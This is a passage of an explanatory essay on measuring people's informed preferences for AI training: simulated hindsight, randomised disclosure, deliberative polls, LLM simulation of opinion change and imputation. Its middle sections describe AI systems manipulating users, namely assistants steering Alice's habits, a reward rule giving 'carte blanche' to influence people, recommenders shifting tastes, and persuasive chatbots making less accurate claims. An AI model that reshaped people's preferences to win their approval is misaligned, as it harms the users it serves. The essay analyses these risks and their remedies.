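A bigger limitation is that the researchers told participants what to want. A real shopper might say she needs 8K resolution, then learn that hardly any films use it and buy the cheaper TV. The experiments didn't test whether a system can predict that change, which is the hard part of predicting an informed preference. They show that simulated hindsight can make a chatbot more truthful about whether a product meets a known requirement. An assistant that had to book a flight without asking would still need to predict how the traveller weighs €50 against a night on a bench.

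### When the assistant changes the person

In the theory behind RLHS, the person's preferences θ never change. If they can change, an assistant could earn her later endorsement by making her easier to please.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries works better than encouraging healthy habits, so it ends up supporting her fast-food routine. Alice is truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start. The assistant may not have hidden any facts from her, so telling her more might not change her verdict.

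In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and rates being shown one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer who rates the next at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as they come in, three conspiracy theories score +100 in total (−100 + 100 + 100). If only Bob's final opinion counts, even the first one is a success, because he is already a believer when he is asked. The paper calls this second rule "final reward" and says it gives systems "carte blanche" to influence people.

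Liang and colleagues' chatbots could not gain anything this way, because the simulated customer had the same requirement before and after the conversation. The problem would arise if a developer collected delayed ratings from real users, or made the simulated users realistic enough to change their minds.

Recommender systems, which choose what people see in a feed, show how this could happen. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes shifted towards whatever they expected to see more of. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. They trained one recommender to maximise engagement at each step and another to maximise it over the long term. The long-term recommender pushed users' tastes towards a single spot, far from where those tastes had started.

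Carroll and colleagues then scored the items each user chose in three ways: by her tastes at the time, her original tastes, and the tastes she would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

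The long-term recommender is the best of the three when judged by the users' tastes at the time, but what it gave them had no value by their original tastes. The last row shows the proposed remedy, which adds the other two scores to the training objective so that the recommender is penalized for serving only the tastes it has created. This reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users' tastes much closer to what they would otherwise have been.

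The remedy also worked when the recommender trained on a model of the users learned from their past choices, without direct access to their tastes. But all the users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues designed the setting so that manipulation would benefit the recommender. The method also requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, and a random feed is an odd proxy for how someone's tastes would naturally develop. The method would penalise a recommender for getting someone interested in chemistry as readily as for getting her interested in conspiracy theories.

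### Deciding whose judgement counts

Other remedies change whose judgement the system is trained to satisfy. The most obvious is to use the person's original preferences throughout, as the fixed requirement in RLHS does. This stops a system from being rewarded just for changing her preferences to ones it can satisfy, but it can hold her to views she would have outgrown. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of a therapy chatbot whose user initially approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without it.

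Serving someone's original preferences can also change those preferences. Suppose Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

An evaluator can instead treat one set of preferences as authoritative, whether or not the person ever holds it. Informed preference is one such standard, as long as it means what the person would choose before an assistant has influenced what she likes. A system that talks the traveller into enjoying nights in terminals would fail this standard. However, someone has to defend the choice of standard, and Derek's case is still a problem because he might choose poetry with all the facts and then hate it.

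The most cautious proposal requires a system to do at least as well as doing nothing, according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one for which any alternative that is better by some of those preferences is worse by others. Alice's assistant could then support her only in ways that both the original and the later Alice would accept. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

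Limiting how far ahead the system plans does not reliably help either. A system that looks only one step ahead can't plan to persuade someone slowly, but it may still choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. A longer horizon includes that loss but makes slow persuasion worthwhile. The paper proves a result for a simple case with two possible sets of preferences. If the person would give higher ratings on average after being influenced, a system scored on the sum of her ratings over a long enough period will always do best by influencing her. This conflicts with Liang and colleagues' bound, which favours simulating as many steps as possible. The two results are compatible only if the standard is something other than the person's changing opinion.

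For a flight, an evaluator can check for influence directly by asking the traveller, before and after the assistant speaks to her, how much she would pay to avoid a night in a terminal. If her answer drops from €80 to €20 although she has learned nothing new about terminals, the assistant is partly responsible for her endorsement of the cheap flight.

### Minimising regret without waiting for it

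*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents Regret-based Preference Optimization (RePO), a method with a similar-sounding aim. RePO is based on the observation that people who compare two unfinished answers judge them partly by imagining how each will probably end and what the writer could have done instead. Standard RLHF ignores this and treats each preference as a sign of how much reward an answer has earned so far.

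RePO replaces reward with regret, in the decision-theoretic sense of a shortfall from the best available result. Suppose a model has written the text q and adds a step o. Its regret is

Reg(q, o) = V*(q) − Q(q, o)

Here V*(q) is the value of continuing optimally from q, and Q(q, o) is the value of adding o and then continuing as the model that wrote the answer would. The probability that someone prefers answer y to answer y′ becomes σ(Reg(y′) − Reg(y)), so people tend to prefer the answer with less regret. Kim and colleagues show that they can calculate this regret from the probabilities the models involved assign to each step, without a separate reward model.

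RePO uses the same ordinary comparisons as RLHF, and nobody reports regret or gives a later judgement. Liang and colleagues designed RLHS to relieve the evaluator of forecasting, because the assistant can distort what she expects, whereas Kim and colleagues' RePO treats her forecast as part of what her preference means. If a traveller compares two answers without knowing about the airport, RePO cannot supply the missing fact.

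RePO does well on standard tests. On AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RePO won 55.1% of comparisons after adjustment for length, against 32.9% for one trained with DPO. Another method, KTO, scored 52.3% and beat RePO on a second test, 63.9% to 60.1%. But the judges in these tests pick the better answer immediately, so the results don't show whether anyone would have fewer regrets. Kim and colleagues also report gains in mathematics, where a correct answer is easy to recognise.

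### Simulated conversations and simulated consequences

Several other methods simulate what happens after an answer, but most stop sooner than RLHS or simulate something else. *CollabLLM* (2025) rewards a reply according to how the rest of the conversation would probably go. This favours asking the traveller a useful question over giving her a hasty answer. But the simulation ends with the conversation, so it doesn't cover what happens after her plane lands.

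*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains an assistant to predict how a user would respond to each draft of its answer. The user sees only the final draft, so the researchers ask a simulated user how she would have replied to the others. These replies are a model's guesses and are only as good as the simulated user. They are also immediate reactions, so she may approve of a draft that doesn't mention the last train.

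Other work simulates effects on the wider world. In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024), one model plays every person and object its answer might affect and writes out what happens to them. Unlike the world model in RLHS, this simulation starts from the answer, so a false claim in the answer could carry over into the simulated consequences. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) trains on longer-term simulated consequences. In safety tests, its method won more than 70% of comparisons on average against the strongest alternative. The paper aims to reduce long-term risk and leaves human feedback on the simulated consequences to future work.

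Training an assistant on a poor simulation can leave it worse than no extra training. *StudentSim* (2026) trained a chess tutor by rewarding it when a simulated student made a better move after its advice. A simulator trained to behave like students produced a better tutor. When GPT-5.4 was only prompted to play the student, the tutor became less accurate than it had been without reinforcement learning and made more severe factual errors. This may be because a strong model can find a good move despite bad advice, so the reward doesn't penalize the tutor's mistakes.

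World models can also become less accurate during training. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) starts with a model that predicted the risk of an action to within 2.4 percentage points on average. Further training on comparisons from a truthful judge, using the same σ formula as ordinary reward models, moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of the model's probability to outcomes that never occur in the situation. The model also began to hold back from safe actions. A developer who uses the assistant as its own world model should therefore keep a separate copy that doesn't go through preference training.

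But a fixed copy can go out of date. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) used a world model to predict how well proposed AI experiments would work. A fixed version gave good feedback early on but became less reliable as the model it was training began making different proposals. An assistant may likewise learn to give advice whose consequences its world model has never had to predict. Training the world model on what actually happened looks like the best solution, since in the Bradley-Terry study such training moved at most 1.4 points of probability to impossible outcomes.

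### Learning from what people do later

Real consequences would make the best training data, but they are scarce and arrive late. One compromise is to train on an immediate signal that correlates with a later one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses the "love" reactions that people give to a chatbot's messages, partly because users who give them are more likely to keep using the service. Across ten past updates, the rate of these reactions predicted by the reward model correlated with the actual rate (r = 0.95).

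That shows the model can predict reactions, but the reactions mostly reflect a positive tone. The paper recommends combining them with checks of accuracy and safety. Continued use is also weak evidence that the advice was right, because people want to return to chatbots that flatter them.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) and *Position* (2026) argue for replacing short-term ratings with measures of long-term well-being, which is a different target from informed preference. These measures would capture harms that people don't notice in a single conversation, such as a gradual loss of skills or friendships.

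*Learning through Discernment* (2026) proposes using later actions instead. A model would predict what the user will do next, then check whether she buys something, returns it, edits the result, repeats her request or cancels. Users often end a conversation politely even when the assistant has failed them, but their later actions, such as not buying anything, can still show the failure. The idea is untested, and as with regret, actions are a biased signal. If the traveller cancels the cheap flight the day after she finds out where it lands, that is good evidence of what she would have chosen if informed. If she finds out only on arrival, it is too late to cancel, so that evidence is missing.

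## Informing people at random and comparing their choices

Randomised disclosure means giving the relevant facts to people picked at random and comparing their choices with those of people who weren't given them. An evaluator can use it to learn what informed travellers choose without telling everyone, which would leave little for the assistant to predict.

### Scoring predictions on a random subset

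Suppose an assistant books flights for 10,000 travellers. It first records, for each traveller, the probability p that she would pay €50 more for the nearer airport if she knew about the distance and the last train. The evaluator then picks 500 travellers at random, shows them those facts and both flights, and lets them choose. The other 9,500 get the usual service.

The assistant has to record its predictions first so that it can't adjust them to the results. It also shouldn't know who will win the lottery, or it could take more care over those travellers. The 500 are picked by lottery because people who look up airports on their own probably differ from people who don't. Since the 500 are a random sample, the assistant's average score on them estimates the average it would have earned on all 10,000.

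A common way to score such predictions is the Brier score, which is the average of (p − Y(1))², where Y(1) is the traveller's informed choice. It is 0 for a system that is always certain and right, and 1 for a system that is always certain and wrong. Here are two systems' predictions for five informed travellers, where 1 means that the traveller chose the nearer airport:

| Traveller | Informed choice | System A's p | Squared error | System B's p | Squared error |
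|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

System A's Brier score is 0.108 and system B's is 0.25. B would have done just as well here by answering 50% every time.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a system gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

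q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p = q. Scoring by the absolute difference between p and the choice would instead reward false confidence. If a system put the chance at 70%, its expected error would be 0.42 if it reported 70% and only 0.30 if it reported 100%.

A system can get a good Brier score even if it ignores the facts. If 95% of travellers choose the nearer airport whether or not they know the facts, always predicting a 95% chance of that choice scores about 0.05. The evaluator should also score a simple baseline that predicts everyone's choice from what uninformed travellers do. The assistant shows some ability to predict informed preferences only if it scores better than this baseline.

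### Who would have changed

Suppose 50% of uninformed travellers choose the nearer airport and 70% of informed ones do. The facts could then change anywhere from 20% to 80% of travellers' choices.

To see why, let r be the percentage of people who would switch away from the nearer airport on learning the facts. Since 50% choose that airport when uninformed, 50 − r percent choose it either way. The share choosing it rises to 70% when people are informed, so 70 − (50 − r) = 20 + r percent switch to it. The remaining 30 − r percent choose the cheap flight either way. No group can be smaller than zero, so r lies between 0 and 30. The total who change their choice is (20 + r) + r = 20 + 2r percent, which ranges from 20% to 80%.

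| Group | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer airport either way | 50% | 20% |
| Cheap flight either way | 30% | 0% |
| Switch to nearer airport | 20% | 50% |
| Switch to cheap flight | 0% | 30% |

If a share p₀ of people choose one of two options without the facts and a share p₁ choose it with them, the share whose choice changes is at least the difference between p₀ and p₁. It is at most p₀ + p₁ or 2 − p₀ − p₁, whichever is smaller. Adding participants would help estimate p₀ and p₁ more precisely but would not narrow this range.

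Knowing more about the participants can narrow the range for how many people's choices the facts would change. Suppose half the travellers are on business and half are backpackers. The facts raise the share choosing the option from 50% to 100% among business travellers and lower it from 50% to 40% among backpackers, so the overall shares are still 50% and 70%. The facts must change the choices of exactly half of the business travellers and between 10% and 90% of the backpackers, so the overall range shrinks to between 30% and 70%.

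We can also get an exact answer by assuming that the facts could only put people off the cheap flight. Nobody would then switch to it, and the answer would be 20%. The assumption is reasonable for a missing train, but would be less reasonable if the list of facts also included a night bus.

### Asking the same person twice

An evaluator could instead ask each traveller to choose, tell her the facts and ask again. This shows which travellers changed their choice, but a traveller's first answer can influence her second. She may also guess what the evaluator hopes to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect.

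*Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015) combined repeated questions with random assignment to study people's choice of light bulbs. Several governments were banning traditional incandescent bulbs, partly on the grounds that shoppers overlooked their running costs. Compact fluorescent lamps (CFLs) use a quarter as much electricity as incandescent bulbs and last about eight times as long.

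The online experiment had 1,533 participants from a panel designed to represent the United States. Each had $10 to spend and made 15 choices between one CFL and four incandescents, at different prices. Participants then read two screens of information. On one screen, the treatment group read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with CFLs, including electricity. The control group read about subjects such as trends in bulb sales. Both groups then made the 15 choices again. The researchers carried out one of each participant's 30 choices, picked at random, so any choice could cost real money.

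At equal prices, about 77% of the informed group chose the CFL, 12 percentage points more than the control group. Based on those shares alone, anywhere from 12% to 58% of people could have changed their choice. In the repeated questions, which tracked individual changes, about 36% of informed participants raised the amount they would pay for the CFL, relative to the incandescents, by $1 to $10, while about 90% of the control group changed that amount by $2 or less. On average, the information raised it by $2.30.

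Following individuals also changed the estimate of how wrong people had been. Researchers who have only group shares sometimes estimate this as the price cut that would have raised sales as much as the information did, which was $0.94 near the market price. But the people whom a small discount would have swayed raised their valuations by $2.11 on average when informed. Allcott and Taubinsky show that the gap can be even wider, because mistakes in opposite directions could cancel out and leave sales unchanged at every price, even though many buyers were badly wrong.

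The researchers had some informed participants skip the first round of choices, to test whether people were sticking to their earlier answers to stay consistent. If they were, those who skipped the round should have valued the CFL more. They valued it $0.44 less, but the margin of error was about $1.50 either way, so the desire to stay consistent could still have lowered the other informed participants' valuations by up to a dollar.

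As a check for demand effects, some participants also read about the CFL's drawbacks, including its mercury content and warm-up time. People trying to please the researchers should have responded more to the one-sided version. Its effect was only $0.35 larger, well within the margin of error. Participants also gave varied answers when asked what the study was for, which makes it less likely that they all biased their choices in the same direction.

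A criticism that is harder to answer is that information may do more than correct mistakes. A screen about electricity bills could lead people to give running costs more weight than they would if they had thought the whole purchase through. Allcott and Taubinsky call their assumption that this does not happen "perhaps the greatest weakness of this approach". They recalculate the results under other assumptions. In most of these, a ban on incandescents does more harm than good because many people still want them after learning the costs, but in two the ban helps.

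The information had little effect in real shops. Research assistants with tablets approached customers in four large home improvement stores and showed a random half of the participants the running costs of the bulbs they planned to buy. Among the roughly 800 people who then bought a relevant bulb, the information raised the CFL's share by 0.4 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −5.0 to 5.8.

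Allcott and Taubinsky suggest that displays in the shops may already have informed the control group, or that customers facing hundreds of packages did not apply what they had learned. In the first case, ordinary purchases were already informed choices, and an evaluator could score predictions against them. In the second, even the treated group's purchases would be a poor ground truth.

### Deliberative polls

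Political scientists have been informing people on a larger scale since April 1994, when 301 people from a random British sample met in Manchester to discuss crime. *Considered Opinions*, by Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, reports the results of this first deliberative poll. In this method, developed by James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire and receives balanced briefing materials. They discuss the issue in small moderated groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the questionnaire again. The aim is to find out what the public would think if it knew more and had thought harder.

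Polls may also include a questionnaire between the first interview and the discussions. According to openDemocracy, comparing the first answers with the last measures the effect of the whole process, including whatever people read once they know they are taking part. Comparing the middle answers with the last isolates the effect of the discussions.

A South Korean poll in 2017 asked people whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among those who took a side, 57.0% wanted to resume before receiving information, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session. The total barely changed during the session, but if the same people took sides each time, anywhere from 0.1% to 81.5% of them could have switched. The organisers could have counted the switchers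 because they questioned the same panel throughout, but they did not release individual answers from the later stages.

Opinions also change because of the news. To account for this, America in One Room, a 2019 poll of more than 500 American voters who met for a weekend of political discussion, included a control group that answered the same questions without attending. But people who accept such an invitation may differ from those who do not, and a control group removes that difference only if attendance is assigned at random.

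In 2002, researchers randomised part of a deliberative poll in Connecticut, which J-PAL, a network that promotes randomised trials, calls the first rigorous trial of the method. Half the participants discussed sharing tax revenue between towns and then the expansion of a local airport. The other half discussed them in reverse order, so each group could serve as a comparison for the other halfway through. Discussion only slightly changed opinions about the airport, which was already a prominent local issue, but it had a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which was not prominent. Informing people may similarly matter most for choices they have barely considered. According to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, only 133 of the 1,032 people in the interview sample took part, so the results may not hold for the other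 87%.

Critics worry that participants follow their group instead of the facts. *Deliberative Distortions* examines whether discussion makes a group's members more alike, pushes them to extremes, or lets some people dominate. It argues that these effects depend on how organisers design the discussion, and that deliberation can undo distortions people bring to it. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites one study in which statements backed by reasons changed more opinions, and another, with 65 participants, in which personal experiences accounted for much of the change. A neighbour's account of a burglary, for example, may give someone a relevant fact or just frighten her.

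*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises another objection, that these polls report a hypothetical public will about options that someone else has chosen. An evaluator of informed preferences wants a hypothetical choice, so only the preset options are a problem. For example, a traveller who must pick between two flights cannot say that she would rather take the train.

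Deliberative polls also lack a fixed list of facts. Participants hear whatever their group and the experts raise, so two groups may learn different things. That suits the study of public opinion, but an evaluator scoring a prediction about a stated set of facts needs a more uniform way to inform people, like the light bulb screens.

### Simulating the informed group

Evaluators would not have to inform anyone if language models could predict how people respond to information, but in most tests against real people, the models have predicted poorly. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a simulated respondent can answer both with and without the facts, so researchers see both choices. However, both answers come from the model rather than from a person.

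Jang and colleagues repeated the South Korean poll with six recent models, each simulating 498 people based on real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. Before the simulated respondents read any information, the share who wanted to resume construction ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, compared with 57% of the real panel. Reading summaries of both sides' arguments lowered support in five of the six models, by up to 28 points, whereas the real panel's support had risen slightly. After the simulated discussions, a majority in all six models wanted to stop construction. The simulations lacked the real event's expert presentations and moderators, but in five of them opinion had already moved in the wrong direction before any discussion.

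In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the UK read three Reddit comments on subjects such as universal basic income and give their opinion before and after. They compared six models' predictions with each person's answers. When the models were given people's real starting opinions, five of the six showed no overall bias in predicting the later ones, and the average errors of all six ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 of a step on a five-point scale. The models predicted changes of opinion too often, and the changes they predicted were too small. Without the real starting opinions they failed altogether, even with descriptions of people's demographics and personality. An assistant may therefore need to know what a person wants now to predict what they would choose if informed.

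The most relevant test for evaluators is *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026). It used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three small, older LLMs predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But their estimates of the messages' average effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. The regressions had the advantage of being trained on real participants' answers.

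Li and Ji then looked for the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had seen no message. In eight of nine comparisons, that prompt made the models' estimates of the messages' effects worse. Predicting uninformed choices well is therefore weak evidence that a system can predict informed ones, and tuning it on ordinary behaviour could make it worse at this.

Evaluators still need real people for the informed group, and two smaller findings also support this. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several effects but did not consistently match their size. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models agreed only slightly with people about which arguments change minds.

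### Understanding the facts

People may not understand a fact they are given. Allcott and Taubinsky ended their cost screen by asking participants how much more the incandescents would cost over eight years. Participants could work out the answer, $40, from the figures in front of them. On the first try, 64% got it right, and 73% had done so after the second. The researchers then told the rest the answer, and 11% still did not type it.

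In a survey at the end, only about 30% of the informed group gave a figure for the savings that matched the one shown on the screen. The information had raised these people's valuations by about a third more than the average increase for the group. If an informed preference requires understanding, many of the informed group's choices were only partly informed, so a system that correctly predicted fully informed choices would have lost points.

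It is safer to rewrite the disclosure until nearly everyone passes the quiz, and to report the results for everyone, than to drop the people who fail. People who pass may also choose differently for other reasons, so the remaining group would no longer be a random sample.

Evaluators can also randomise which facts people receive, to test how much the selection matters. In the light bulb experiment, only some participants learned about mercury and warm-up times, and this made little difference. In the flight example, an evaluator could tell one group about the last train and another about both the last train and the night bus, then compare their choices.

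### When informing becomes persuading

A chatbot seems well suited to informing people because it can answer their questions and rephrase whatever they don't understand. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues ran randomised trials with 2,858 people in total. Talking to an AI about political issues strengthened participants' belief in true statements and weakened their belief in false ones as much as searching the internet did.

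But chatbots can also persuade. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a study in which AISI and several universities tested 19 models on more than 76,000 people. The researchers told the models to persuade people of one of 707 political positions, then compared their opinions afterwards with those of a control group. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one percentage point to the effect. Prompting a model to emphasise facts and evidence worked much better, making it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade did.

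The techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. AISI does not conclude that false claims persuade better than true ones. Models that make more claims may run out of reliable ones. The most persuasive conversations also look like informative ones, so an evaluator can't tell from a transcript full of checkable claims whether the assistant was informing the traveller or pushing her towards a particular airline.

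*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes deliberative polls as a standard for telling the two apart. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, most of them about policy proposals that earlier polls had covered and the rest about travel. Across 65 proposals, the average shifts in opinion after the policy conversations tended to go in the same direction as the shifts in the polls. There was no such pattern after the travel conversations, so discussing the proposals probably caused it.

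However, the polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the conversations did not. Average shifts can also match even if different people changed their minds. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a match does not show that a chatbot changes minds the way deliberation does. A large mismatch would be a good reason to investigate a model, but a match is weak evidence that the model only informs people.

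A more direct check is to have two people with opposite aims write up the same facts. One might work for the cheap airline and the other for its rival, while a third person confirms that both versions are accurate and complete. Suppose 58% of travellers choose the nearer airport after reading the first version and 70% after reading the second. The 12-point gap is due to presentation, and a system that doesn't know which version people will read can't predict the informed choice more precisely than that. If the gap is small, the evaluator can treat the choices as a response to the facts.

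### Paying people to find out what they want

People can only learn some facts for themselves. A person may have to try new software for a week to learn what it is worth to her, and she may not bother just to answer a survey. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) work out in theory how to reward people for making that effort.

The starting point is a standard method in which each person states the most she would pay and the researcher then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys at that price. She does best to answer honestly, but an honest answer can be a rough guess. Rough guesses don't bias the average if their errors cancel out, but people who have read the same misleading thing will make the same error.

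In one of the paper's examples, the software is worth €1 to half the population and nothing to the rest, and trying it properly takes more than €1 of effort, so nobody does. Everyone reads a free review instead. Half the time, the reviewer correctly tells each reader whether the software would suit her. The other half of the time, the reviewer praises it to everyone. Readers can't tell which kind of review they have, so a reader who sees praise should put the chance that the software suits her at two-thirds, and she offers €0.67. If the reviewer praised it to everyone, the average offer is €0.67. If the review was accurate, half the readers offer €0.67 and half offer nothing, for an average of €0.33. The true average value is €0.50, so anyone who already knew that the software suits half the population would do better to ignore the survey.

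Camara and colleagues add a bet in which each person, before stating her own price, predicts the average price that the others will state. A proper scoring rule determines her reward. To predict well, she needs to know which kind of review people read. If her review praised the software but she tries it and finds it useless, she knows that the reviewer praised it to everyone. A large enough reward makes trying the software worthwhile. As more people try it, their offers become more accurate, the average becomes easier to predict, and the reward for further effort shrinks. People stop learning when their remaining errors are nearly unrelated, and such errors cancel in the average.

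The guarantee depends on which equilibrium people reach. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody could gain by changing only their own behaviour. As the number of participants grows, there is always an equilibrium in which the survey recovers the population's true average. There may also be bad equilibria. If people start with no information and nobody tries the software, they all state the same price, which is easy to predict, so nobody has a reason to try the software. Even then, the estimate is at least as good as the best guess of someone who knew the odds beforehand but surveyed nobody.

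The same guarantees are impossible for many other statistics, including how many people would buy at a given price. Suppose the nearer airport is worth an extra €80 to half the travellers in one population and nothing extra to the rest, while in a second population it is worth an extra €40 to everyone. The average is €40 in both, but half of the first population would pay a €50 surcharge and nobody in the second would. Travellers who have not worked out what the airport is worth to them will say €40 in either case. Betting on the average gives them no reason to work it out, because one traveller's value gives no information about the others'. Camara and colleagues prove that for statistics like this, no mechanism can guarantee even the weaker standard in every equilibrium.

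Their positive result also assumes an unlimited budget, a very large sample and participants who start with the same beliefs about the odds. They leave testing the method on real people to future work. Even if the method works, an evaluator could use it only to check whether a system is right about average values. But an assistant choosing between two flights that differ in price by €50 has to predict which travellers value the nearer airport at more than €50. When someone can tell travellers about the airport and the trains, randomised disclosure directly measures the share who value it that much.

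## Estimating informed preferences from people who already know more

Some knowledge takes years to acquire, so an evaluator can't teach it to a random sample of people by showing them information on a screen. She may also have only old records and no way to contact the people in them. But some of those people probably knew the relevant facts when they chose. Imputation uses their choices to estimate what similar people who knew less would have wanted if informed.

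### How imputation works

Political scientists developed the method to estimate how people would vote if they knew more about politics. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, describes the usual steps:

1. **Knowledge:** Give people a quiz, with questions such as which party controls each house of Congress. Convert each score to a number K between 0 and 1.
2. **Choices and characteristics:** Record what each person chose, along with characteristics such as age, income and religion.
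3. **Model:** Fit a regression that predicts choices from knowledge, the characteristics, and the interactions between them. The interactions allow knowledge to affect different kinds of people differently.
4. **Prediction:** Set everyone's K to 1, leave everything else as it is, and calculate each person's new probability of making the choice. The average is the estimated informed share.

With a single characteristic X, the regression is

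P(Y = 1) = σ(a + bK + cX + dKX)

where σ is the same curve that reward models use. Inside the σ, full knowledge adds b for people with X = 0 and b + d for people with X = 1. Without the last term, knowledge would have to push both groups in the same direction.

Suppose an evaluator has records of 1,000 travellers who chose between the two flights. Some knew how far from the city the cheap flight lands, when the last train leaves, and that a night bus runs after the flight arrives.

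| Travellers | Informed | Of these, chose nearer airport | Uninformed | Of these, chose nearer airport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 backpackers | 100 | 30 (30%) | 500 | 200 (40%) |
| 400 business travellers | 300 | 240 (80%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |

Let K be 1 for informed travellers and X be 1 for business travellers. The regression gives a = −0.41, b = −0.44, c = 0.41 and d = 1.83. With K = 1, a backpacker's probability of choosing the nearer airport is σ(−0.85), or 30%, and a business traveller's is σ(1.39), or 80%. If everyone were informed, about 180 backpackers and 320 business travellers would choose the nearer airport, or 50% of the total, compared with the actual share of 52%.

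Of the 400 informed travellers, 67.5% chose the nearer airport. An evaluator who assumed that everyone else would do the same would be far off, because most of the informed travellers were travelling on business. Imputation corrects for this by comparing uninformed backpackers with informed backpackers.

In this example, the model only reproduces the percentages in the table. Real studies use about 20 characteristics, and hardly any two people match on all of them. The model handles combinations with little or no data by assuming that the characteristics' effects add up inside the σ. The precision of a group's estimate also depends on how many of its members are informed. The 30% for backpackers comes from 100 people, so its margin of error is about 9 points.

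### What informed voters would want

The best-known application is *Uninformed votes* (1996), in which the political scientist Larry Bartels studied the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. A voter's actual probability of choosing a candidate differed from the probability imputed to them if fully informed by about ten percentage points on average. These differences partly cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have if everyone had been fully informed, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better.

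In *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels reports that the popular vote differed from the imputed result by three points on average, enough to swing a close election. He argues that voters' mistakes don't fully cancel out when millions misunderstand the same fact or see the same advertisement. However, in a later version of the model that also predicted whether people would vote, more knowledge mainly raised turnout and strengthened people's existing leanings, and the few changed votes largely cancelled out.

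*Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) applied imputation to policy questions from the 1988 and 1992 election surveys. Althaus found that opinion surveys often misrepresent the public's views because people know little about politics and some groups know much less than others. Ahlstrom-Vij reports from Althaus's 2003 book that full information changed the public's overall support for a policy by 6.5 points on average and an individual's probability of supporting it by 12.8 points. Informed opinion was less conservative on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on morality and the limits of government.

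Ahlstrom-Vij also gives an example from a 2017 British survey of 2,194 people that included six knowledge questions. Imputation raised support for remaining in the European Union from 49.4% to 54.5%. Remain lost the 2016 referendum with 48.1%.

In these studies, "fully informed" means answering every quiz question correctly. Ahlstrom-Vij defends this definition by arguing that someone who can name several foreign leaders probably knows a lot else about politics. Quiz scores correlate with interviewers' impressions of how informed people are and with how much they take part in politics. He also points out that imputation changes opinions most in groups that tend to know less, such as people who dropped out of high school. But the method would tend to produce that pattern anyway, because it raises low scores the most.

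A general quiz can also miss the facts that matter for a particular choice. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, found that specific facts, such as whether crime was rising or how much the government spent on foreign aid, influenced people's opinions in ways that general knowledge scores did not adequately capture. An evaluator should therefore test people on the stated facts.

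People with high scores can also have false beliefs. In a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said inflation had got worse under President Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. According to Bartels, such errors are often most common among people who are generally well informed about politics. If the model sets everyone's score to the maximum, its estimates may reflect these people's mistakes as well as their knowledge.

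### When informed people have different tastes

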